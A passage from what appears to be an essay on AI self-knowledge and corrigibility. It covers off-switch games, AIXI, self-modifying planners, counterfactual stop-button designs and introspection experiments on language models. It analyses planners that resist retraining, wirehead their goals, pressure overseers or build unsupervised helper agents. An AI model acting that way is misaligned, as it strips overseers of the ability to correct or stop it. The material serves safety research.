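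An obvious objection is that the agent would still nearly always defer. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people often send misleading signals about what they want. The second answer seems stronger when the agent doubts humans than when it doubts itself. We have considerable evidence that people misreport their preferences, but the argument about conditionalization shows only that an agent's self-doubt should be above zero. With the greenhouse numbers, self-doubt would have to reach 40% to matter by itself, whereas about 1% would be enough for an agent as confident as Rob.

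### Private information and later variants

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files by running a piece of code. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

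| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The user can then also infer from the assistant's waiting that the code is modern.

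The assistant bypasses the user here because each knows something the other doesn't. If the user knew everything the assistant knew, or the assistant could report everything it knew, always deferring would be optimal again. Neither of Neth's reasons applies, because the user is perfectly rational, nobody sends a misleading signal, and the assistant has no doubts about its own updating.

However, partly improving the user's information can reduce the user's oversight. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the user sees only the first digit. If the user sees the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to act without waiting on one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user gets fewer chances to say no. Garber and colleagues point out that this should worry us if the payoffs leave out some of what people care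 about.

Asking can also carry a penalty, and Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed earlier that the original result depends on there being none. With a reliable operator, the greenhouse planner would stop asking once the penalty for a question exceeded 4.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility, and for modelling a robot that never learns the human's preferences. In their version, the human compares pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and sometimes picks the wrong one when the two are nearly as good. The robot uses machine learning to estimate the human's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to defer. They confirm that the robot will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is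 uncertain about the human's utility.

This is a more realistic account of human error, but like the original, it assumes that the robot updates by Bayes' rule and has no reason within the game to doubt that it will. Both Garber's and Benavoli's versions relax the AI system's assumptions about people but leave its confidence in its own later beliefs unchanged.

### Information that a planner takes at face value

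Information can also harm a planner that expects no mistakes. Suppose the water level in the greenhouse tank is equally likely to be low, medium or high. Opening a valve gains 3 if the level is medium and loses 2 otherwise. Without further information, opening it has an expected value of (−2 + 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so the planner leaves it closed and gets 0.

Now add two sensors. One sends a signal whenever the water is not high, and the other whenever it is not low. The planner understands each signal but doesn't notice when a signal fails to arrive.

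| Actual level | Signals received | Levels the planner considers possible | Value it expects from opening the valve | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Not high" | Low, middle | +0.5 | −2 |
| Middle | Both | Middle | +3 | +3 |
| High | "Not low" | Middle, high | +0.5 | −2 |

The planner opens the valve at every level and averages −1/3. The sensors make it worse off, although neither ever sends a false signal.

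The example uses the same pattern of possibilities, with different numbers, as one in the economist John Geanakoplos's *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021). The planner's beliefs about the level are never false, and they satisfy positive introspection. But negative introspection, the principle that a planner knows what it doesn't know, fails. When the water is low, the planner doesn't know that the water is at the middle level. It also can't rule out the middle level, where it would know this, so it doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge. If it did, it could rule out the middle level, where it would have received both signals, and conclude that the water is low. A planner that reasoned this way at every level would open the valve only at the middle one and average +1.

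A failure of negative introspection doesn't always do harm. Geanakoplos proves that more information can never hurt, whatever the choice at stake, if the planner's information meets three conditions:

- It never rules out the actual state.
- It satisfies positive introspection.
- Its sets of possibilities are nested, which means that any two of them either don't overlap or one contains the other.

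If any of these conditions fails, the planner would do better with less information in at least one decision. In the tank example, the third condition fails because "low or middle" and "middle or high" overlap and neither contains the other.

The planner with the unreliable calendar also violates negative introspection (axiom 5), but its sets of possibilities (Fresh alone, or Fresh and Stale) are nested, so reading the calendar can't make it worse off on average. When the sets are nested, dropping axiom 5 doesn't imply that the planner will make bad decisions.

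Failures of positive introspection can also do harm. Another of Geanakoplos's examples also has three equally likely states. The agent learns nothing in the first and third, and in the second it rules out only the first. It is offered a bet that pays −2, −2 and +3 in the three states respectively. In the first and third states it expects to lose 1/3, so it declines. In the second it expects to gain 0.5, so it accepts and loses 2. Its average payoff is −2/3, compared with 0 if it had learned nothing.

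Geanakoplos's agents take each piece of information at face value and don't realise that they are making a mistake. If the greenhouse planner were like this, it would probably accept the sensors if offered them, because it would expect better information to lead to better decisions. If it could predict its later beliefs but not correct them, it would see that it was going to open the valve at every level, and would refuse the sensors. If it could work out in advance which signals would arrive at each level, and remembered this when it read the sensors, it would understand what a missing signal meant and have good reason to accept them.

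## Planners whose model of the world leaves themselves out

The greenhouse planner with two sensors made bad decisions because it didn't detect when a signal was missing. A planner can also make bad decisions because its model of the world doesn't include the planner itself. This does no harm in AlphaGo, since nothing on a Go board can damage the program. But a planner that controls physical equipment can affect its own hardware or its own goal, and it can't predict those effects if its model leaves out the hardware and the goal. Some designers leave part of the planner out on purpose, because a planner that doesn't foresee a shutdown has no reason to prevent one.

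### AIXI, a planner outside its world

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a plain account of it. AIXI starts by considering every computable environment and gives each one a weight that shrinks exponentially with its complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program for it. It updates these weights as observations and rewards come in. At each step it looks for the course of action that maximises

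Σ w(ν) × (expected total reward in ν),

where the sum covers every environment ν, and w(ν) is its current weight. Other agents can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward on average over all of them, using AIXI's starting weights. No real computer could do this calculation, so AIXI serves only as a theoretical standard.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI treats its environment as a person treats a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player chooses which button to press. *Embedded Agency* points out that such dualistic agents have to be larger than their environment, whereas a real agent is a small part of its environment.

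More data wouldn't correct the mistake. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute for that. So if an environment contains a second AIXI, or the machine AIXI runs on, AIXI's hypotheses don't include the true description of that environment.

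Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, considers what this means for an AIXI that could drop an anvil on its own hardware. AIXI can learn that anvils crush things, and even how to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at the cells that store its memories. But it will stay confident that damage to its body can never corrupt those memories. Some of its hypotheses allow its observations to end, but Bensinger interprets these as predictions that everything ends, not that the world continues without AIXI.

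*The Problem with AIXI* reports that Hutter suggested having a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI would then avoid lifting anvils without understanding why. But the person has to foresee each kind of damage, since a punishment after the anvil has landed comes too late.

Readers of Bensinger's essay disagreed about how much AIXI could work out from experience. One imagined an AIXI spread over several machines in different places. Whenever it lost a machine, it would find it could no longer see or act there, so it could learn to protect the others. Another proposed several AIXIs that could read each other's inputs. If an anvil fell on one, the others would see its inputs turn to garbage and might conclude that anvils would do the same to them. A critic replied that an AIXI that watches another being destroyed has only received one more observation, because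 its own inputs continue as before.

Another reader pointed out that young children also make fatal mistakes about their own bodies unless their parents stop them. Bensinger agreed that a planner needs more than the right kind of model to stay safe, and said his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI could eventually form a concept of death. The example of the machines in different places shows that AIXI could learn to avoid partial damage. Total destruction is harder because AIXI can't survive it to learn from it. People can't either, but they can consider the hypothesis that they are the same kind of thing as someone who has died.

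### Treating actions as part of the world

An obvious fix is to let AIXI explain its own actions with the same laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this version, which they call joint AIXI. The original AIXI looks for programs that predict observations given its actions, whereas joint AIXI looks for programs that produce the whole history, including its actions. Each action it takes is therefore evidence about which program is right, so joint AIXI follows a kind of evidential decision theory.

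Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter tested it in about the simplest possible world, where each observation repeats the planner's last action, as when a planner switches a lamp on or off and then sees whether it is lit. They proved that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. Its predictions repeatedly fall short of certainty by at least some fixed amount, so the probability it gives to the observations as a whole shrinks towards zero. The original AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it gives the rule some positive weight from the start and no observation ever counts against the rule.

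The probabilities the predictor gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the chance that the history ends. Rescaling them to add up to exactly 1 changes the result. The predictor then eventually becomes almost certain of the right observation in any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions the planner takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

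The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI, like the original, is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so its beliefs guarantee almost nothing about what it will do. But joint AIXI might never choose the sequence of actions that causes the problem, which no program could produce, so it is still unknown whether it would behave well in practice. The result supports the claim that a planner can treat its actions as part of the world and still fail to learn what they do, but not the broader claim that AIXI fails once it is part of the world.

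Other variants give the planner more of a self-model:

- **Reflective AIXI** can consult a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which themselves use the device. This makes the planner no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include planners like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they don't know how such a planner would treat improvements to itself.
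- **Self-AIXI** is uncertain about its own strategy as well as its environment, and keeps a model of each. It looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model for what it will do after that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.
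- **Space-time embedded agents** go furthest. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe agents that the environment itself computes, so no boundary separates the two. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this covers every problem of embeddedness, but think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Three ways to value the future

Knowing that a planner is aware its goal can change isn't enough to predict what it will do about it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three planners that differ only in how they value the future. At each step t, a planner picks an ordinary action and the utility function (or the policy, its rule for choosing actions) it will have at the next step. A utility function uₜ scores each step between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between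 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

Write hₜ for everything that has happened in the world up to step t. Eₚ is an expectation that assumes the planner will go on following its present plan. Eᵣ is an expectation that takes into account how modifications will change its later choices. The three planners value an action at step t as follows:

- Hedonistic: Eₚ[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]
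- Ignorant: Eₚ[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- Realistic: Eᵣ[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

The hedonistic planner scores each later step using the utility function it will have at that step. The other two score every step using their present utility function. Only the realistic planner takes into account that a modified planner will act differently.

The hedonistic planner's best move is to adopt a utility function that scores every outcome 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for playing chess and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "always 1". Once it does, it may stop caring about chess and care only that nobody changes the function back.

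The ignorant planner is indifferent to self-modification. It assumes that it will act the same afterwards, so it assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. It can therefore damage itself by accident, much as AIXI might with the anvil. Everitt and colleagues expect most planners with a dualistic picture of the world to be of this kind. However, a planner whose model includes self-modification can still rank its actions by the ignorant formula. Ignorance in this sense describes how the planner chooses, so an ignorant planner might have accurate beliefs about itself that never affect its choices.

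The realistic planner avoids harmful modifications. If a new policy would act worse, by the planner's present goal, in some situation that might arise, that possibility lowers the expected value of adopting it, so the planner chooses something else. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such a planner starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will choose equally good actions in the situations that actually come up. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown a weaker result, that one of the best policies never modifies itself. This is also true of ignorant planners, for whom harmful modifications can tie for best.

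| Planner | Judges the future by | Predicts its later choices from | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later goals | Its present plan (the result is the same either way) | In favour | It cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present plan | Indifferent | It damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will really have | Against harmful changes | It resists correction |

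Omohundro's informal argument for goal preservation therefore applies only to the realistic planner. Everitt and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend building planners that can predict the effects of self-modification.

They also concede that realistic planners have drawbacks. If the designers got the goal wrong, such a planner will resist their attempts to correct it. A planner meant to learn its goal over time may modify itself to stop learning, and one meant to explore may stop exploring. The proof also assumes that the planner knows what each modification would do and can calculate the best policy. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify is not guaranteed to be harmless when an agent's rationality is limited.

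### The three planners on Friday

Everitt and colleagues leave out changes that other people make to a planner, and on Friday the operators do the retraining. But the three formulas extend naturally to this case. Suppose that each goal scores the rest of the year on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Present goal (harvest) | Goal after retraining (saving water) |
|---|---|---|
| The greenhouse keeps watering | 8 | 1 |
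| The greenhouse saves water | 2 | 9 |

Locking the watering schedule on Thursday loses 1 point, and nearly all of the year comes after Friday. In a separate case, the operators let the planner decide whether the retraining happens. The retraining is then a self-modification in the original sense, because the planner chooses it.

| Planner | Schedule left alone | Schedule locked | What it does on Thursday | If it can decide about the retraining |
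|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 0 | Waters as usual | Accepts it (9 against 8) |
| Ignorant | 8 | 7 | Waters as usual | Doesn't mind (8 against 8) |
| Realistic | 2 | 7 | Locks the schedule | Refuses it (2 against 8) |

The hedonistic planner leaves the schedule alone, because saving water is better by the goal it will have after Friday. But given the choice, it would refuse the retraining if the new goal could score at most 5. The ignorant planner expects to keep watering whatever happens, so it sees no reason to give anything up for the lock, and it ends up with 2 points by its present goal instead of the 8 it expected.

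All three planners have the same goal on Thursday and could hold the same beliefs about Friday. An analyst who knew the goal and the beliefs would still need to know how the planner uses those beliefs. Thursday's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell the hedonistic planner from the ignorant one, although the hedonistic planner would welcome further changes to its goal and the ignorant one would be indifferent to them.

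### Planning in a deliberately wrong model

Everitt and colleagues regard such ignorance as a design fault, but Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, deliberately designs a planner with something close to it. He describes the planner with two diagrams. The *learning world* is the planner's real situation, in which it acts, records what happens and learns from the record to predict its surroundings. The *planning world* is a model that the planner builds from those predictions at each step and searches for the best course of action. Designers normally want the planning world to match the learning world as closely as possible, but in counterfactual planning they make it differ in some chosen way. The planner finds the best action in the altered world and then takes it in the real one.

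One simple change is to end the planning world after a fixed number of steps. A greenhouse planner whose planning world ended on Thursday night would never lock its schedule, because its calculations wouldn't include Friday.

Holtman's main example is a stop button. In the learning world, the planner has an operating mode, "go" or "stop". In "go" it takes the best action from its planning world, and in "stop" it does nothing. The mode switches to "stop" when someone presses the button, when a time limit is reached, or when the expected score in the planning world is so high that the planner must have become unexpectedly powerful. The planning world contains none of these mechanisms, so people there may press the button, but the planner carries on as before.

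The planner therefore has no direct incentive to keep people from pressing the button. Even if it predicts that someone is about to do so, it expects to lose nothing, so effort spent stopping them would be wasted. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to be uncertain about its goal for this to hold.

Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent planner would notice that the button stands in the way of its reward and eventually want to get rid of it. He answers that the objection confuses two agents. Only the planner in the planning world maximises that reward, and in that world the button does nothing. The planner in the learning world just carries out the resulting actions. One could call it rational too by inventing a reward for following its policy exactly, but one can do that for any behaviour.

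This answer seems right for a planner that has this structure. More intelligence helps it find better plans, but it still searches for them using a model of the world in which the button has no effect. The answer is less reassuring for a planner that emerges from training, because its designers may not be able to choose what its model leaves out.

A second design lets people correct the planner's goal through an input terminal. Holtman first describes a version that models the terminal accurately and scores each step by whatever reward function the terminal supplies at the time. This planner can expect 10 points from making ten paperclips, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ if it gets the terminal to supply a reward function it chose, so it has a very strong incentive to control the terminal. This is another form of the hedonistic planner's incentive. In the safer version, the planning world scores every step by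 the present reward function, even if the terminal later supplies a different one.

A planner that doesn't know about its own goal is safer than one that does. In the greenhouse example, it would leave the schedule alone on Thursday and let the retraining go ahead on Friday. Unlike the realistic planner, it wouldn't protect its goal from bad changes, and it relies on people to make good ones.

### The incentives that remain

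Holtman acknowledges that a planner may still have some reasons to interfere, which he calls indirect incentives. Most of them arise because the planning world still contains people and physical objects.

The planner's goal might give it a reason to control the button, for example if the goal explicitly rewards stopping people from pressing it. More worryingly, the people in the planning world think the button works and act accordingly. If the planner could achieve more by pressuring them, it might expect the pressure to work better when they can't reach the button. It would then have an incentive to control the button, even though the button itself is no threat to it. Holtman says this incentive disappears if the planner always expects its overseers to press the button in time.

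Other effects are harder to foresee. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, the people in the planning world attacked the planner because their input terminal didn't work. Similarly, the greenhouse planner might predict that the operators will retrain it on Friday, see no change and shut off the water by hand. It would then have a reason to prepare on Thursday, even though it doesn't expect its goal to change.

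The planner doesn't care what signal the terminal will send, but it may still want the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far away and give the planner an easier source of metal nearby. The planner can also be mostly indifferent to the parts of its own computer between its inputs and outputs, and might damage them while pursuing something else. This is the anvil problem again, and Holtman responds partly as Hutter did, by putting sensors around the computer and penalizing anything that sets them off.

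The planner might also build a second agent to help it. It would have no reason to give that agent a stop button, since a button would only interfere with its goal. Stopping the planner wouldn't necessarily stop the second agent, and Holtman regards this as an unsolved problem. He concludes that designers can lower the overall risk by combining safeguards, but can never prove that it is zero.

### Would a predictor without self-awareness be safer?

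Even an AI system that only makes predictions can change the world if people act on them. Abram Demski's story about a prediction system called the Predict-O-Matic raises the worry that such a system might make self-fulfilling prophecies. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that it wouldn't do so by default, and offered a prize for a convincing story of how things could go wrong. The system's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that tends to make accurate predictions, but he thought the system would treat it like any other object unless special code made the system identify itself with it. A person doesn't understand brains just by having one, and a learning system likewise has to discover facts about itself by observation.

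Evan Hubinger disagreed, arguing that machine learning favours simple models. A system that has to model itself could store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the Predict-O-Matic. A simpler system would use the same machinery for both, and so would in effect identify with its self-model. John_Maxwell replied that the training data usually contains nothing about the learning system, so there is no second copy to remove. Hubinger answered that training tends to simplify the model rather than the data, and that in modern systems training also produces the prediction machinery.

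The closest John_Maxwell and Hubinger came to agreement was that such a system might find its own predictions unusually easy to predict. John_Maxwell thought this fell short of the system being aware of itself as an entity. Someone can expect all staplers to work alike without concluding that the stapler they keep seeing around the office is always the same one. Hubinger still thought that the pressure towards simplicity would rule out a dualist system, but he acknowledged that his argument depends on the data containing enough information about the system to make it build a self-model.

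Lukas Finnveden argued that if a system's predictions affect the outcomes it is scored on, training will favour systems that find self-fulfilling answers, since those answers come true. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the system trained only on data it couldn't affect and then stopped learning. John_Maxwell objected that the system can't use its own prediction as evidence, because it doesn't know what the prediction will be until it has made it. Demski thought the system could have a good idea of what it was about to predict without knowing exactly.

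Demski also pointed out that self-fulfilling predictions can arise without anyone looking for them. Suppose the greenhouse operators ask a predictor each evening how much water they will use the next day, then use 50 litres plus half the forecast. The predictor has no model of itself or its influence, and simply forecasts the amount they used that day. If it starts with a forecast of 60 litres, they use 80. It then forecasts 80 and they use 90, then 95, and so on towards 100, where the forecast comes true.

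A predictor without self-awareness has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. If the operators always used exactly the forecast amount, every forecast would come true, and accuracy would give no reason to choose one over the rest. A system that deliberately searched for self-fulfilling answers would have to choose among them, and could steer the operators by its choice. The predictor without self-awareness therefore seems safer in one important respect, because it won't pick an answer for its effects on people. But its answers still have effects, which may be bad.

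Even this advantage might not last in a capable learner. Holtman points out that a planner's record of what happened also shows what the planner did in each situation. A second learning system could use this record to learn to predict the planner's choices, which Holtman describes as a type of self-knowledge. His planners may have such knowledge, but their designs never use it to build the planning world. He also allows that facts about the planner's own computer could enter the planning world through ordinary observation, depending on how the learning system works.

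Self-knowledge of this kind can even make a planner worse at planning. Holtman describes a learned model that ignores the action the planner is considering and predicts what happens from its representation of the planner's hardware. The model could fit the past record perfectly, because the hardware always produced the action the planner took. But if the greenhouse planner used the model to consider saving water for once, the model would predict that the planner was going to water as usual. Holtman expects a preference for simple models, together with some random actions during training, to prevent this in most cases.

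Holtman also proposes a predictor that is safer for a different reason. His counterfactual oracle computes its answer for a planning world where people see only a blank screen. It can know that it is an oracle and that people read its answers, but it gains nothing by influencing them, because nobody in the planning world sees an answer. This makes it well suited to warnings, which tell people what will happen if they do nothing so that they can prevent it. For other questions it can be inaccurate. If the greenhouse operators would use 70 litres without a forecast, the oracle will predict 70, and after reading this they will use 85. The oracle also has to learn what people do when they see a blank screen, although its screen is never blank in the real world. He suggests that it could learn this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question.

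## What current AI systems know about themselves

The analyst decided what the planner knew about itself in the greenhouse examples, but we have to find out by experiment what an existing AI system knows about itself. Most of the experiments use language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and AI agents. These models are trained on text full of people describing their own thoughts, so they can produce fluent descriptions of their own beliefs and motives, whether or not those descriptions are accurate. A good experiment therefore needs to test the model on a fact about itself that the experimenter can check, and usually to compare the model's answers with an outsider's.

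### Predicting their own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict it. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked for the second character of the answer it would give, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour, trained other models on the same facts, and tested them all on new tasks.

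Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's (36.6%). Further training, which included no questions about GPT-4o itself, changed that model's behaviour. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%).

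Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate their answer internally and then read off the property they were asked to predict. That would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether pushback would make them change an answer. Llama predicted its own response to pushback correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

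Newer models do no better on questions of that kind. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often models behaved in ways such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules. They then asked each model to predict how its rates would vary across situations. The twelve entries came from six companies and included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

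| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
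| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models did differ from each other, especially in tests where they acted as agents, so there was something for them to know. But a model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general. The most advanced models had no detectable advantage in self-knowledge. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. (In the agent tests the models saw only the opening situation, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.)

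A general theory of how AI systems behave might let a typical planner predict its own behavior well enough to preserve its goals. The theory would be least reliable for a planner with an unusual goal, which is the kind of planner that the deceptive alignment argument is about.

### Describing what training taught them

Models do better at describing some habits they learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself: LLMs Are Aware of Their Learned Behaviors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe the habit. One model wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

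*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a result by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, which general knowledge of AI could not explain because the weights were random. Plunkett and colleagues caution that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their own decisions as they made them. The difference is unimportant for most safety arguments, because a greenhouse planner that could report its new goal after Friday's retraining would know that goal in either case.

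Training a model to describe itself can also make the description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records. But the training changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Facts that an outsider could work out

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lenient definition of introspection. A model's report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. In the paper's example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

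The sampling temperature does help cause such a report, but through its effect on the sentence, which anyone can read. In an experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged the temperature from their own sentences no better than other models did, and no better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting. The critics therefore require privileged access, meaning the model must use internal information that an outsider doesn't have.

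Models have failed this stricter test in other areas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a study that compared models' statements about grammar with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The overview calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

One experiment came close to testing whether models know their own beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They used the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, to measure how strongly each answer was represented. The models then predicted which of three classes that strength fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the answer it had learned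 in training. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input codes for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time. Llama's score therefore doesn't show that it was examining its own beliefs.

### Noticing an inserted concept

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models could detect an internal state that the text didn't reveal. Lindsey computed the pattern of activations for a concept such as "dust" and added it to a model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to notice one. The successful answers mentioned an injection before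 the model had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

Lindsey also tested whether models know what they meant to say. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked about it afterwards. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on an internal record of what it had been about to say, which Lindsey could falsify.

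The 20% figure may underestimate what models can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, a model with public weights. Disabling the part of its activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that training models to deny having thoughts also leads them to deny detections. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of detection inside a Qwen model that denied noticing anything. Showing the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

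It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that when models named the wrong concept, they tended to choose common, concrete words such as "apple", whichever concept the experimenters had injected. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's basic result had held in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, but these models often mistook the prompt for an injected thought. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "manipulated by the text" as a separate answer. A model with this ability might notice that its state is unusual without learning much about the cause.

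In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the information in a model's activations with what the model can report. They disturbed the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in training, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the activations that followed the disturbance 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of the main training, the classifier's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%.

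In the early model, as in Williamson's blood-pressure example, the information was present but not available for answering the question. The later success doesn't require a general ability to inspect one's own reasoning, because the information was so easy to find. A classifier could recover the sentence 37.2% of the time even before any training, when the network's weights were random.

### Predicting their own success

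A planner needs to know its own abilities to judge whether to ask for help or whether a plan is beyond it. In one test, Blandfort and Pawar had models predict how their accuracy would vary from subject to subject. When the models were given only a description, their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their results. Seeing the questions raised this to 0.43, but asking about AI agents in general gave a correlation almost as high, at 0.40. The other models' average results predicted a model's own results far better, with a correlation of 0.83.

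Models mostly find the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so a model had little to know about itself in particular and could have done well just by knowing what AI systems usually find difficult.

Earlier work tested models' predictions about single questions instead of whole subjects. In a 2022 study described by Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly before they answered it. Models of roughly GPT-3's level were somewhat better at predicting their own performance than each other's, though the results were mixed.

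### Combining what they know

Closure would require a model to combine any facts it has learned, even from unrelated documents. Binder and colleagues report that research up to 2024 found this difficult for models that couldn't write out their reasoning. Their own experiment was an exception, because models could predict the second character of an answer, which takes two steps, finding the answer and then the character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) also describes models as much less capable without written reasoning, but adds that they can do a growing amount without it. Today's models therefore probably have less difficulty combining facts.

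These results fit the step-by-step models of belief better than the standard one. A conclusion that a language model writes down becomes part of its input, so the model can use it in another step. If the greenhouse planner were a language model, it might fail to connect its two beliefs about Friday when answering immediately, but succeed when it can write out its reasoning first.

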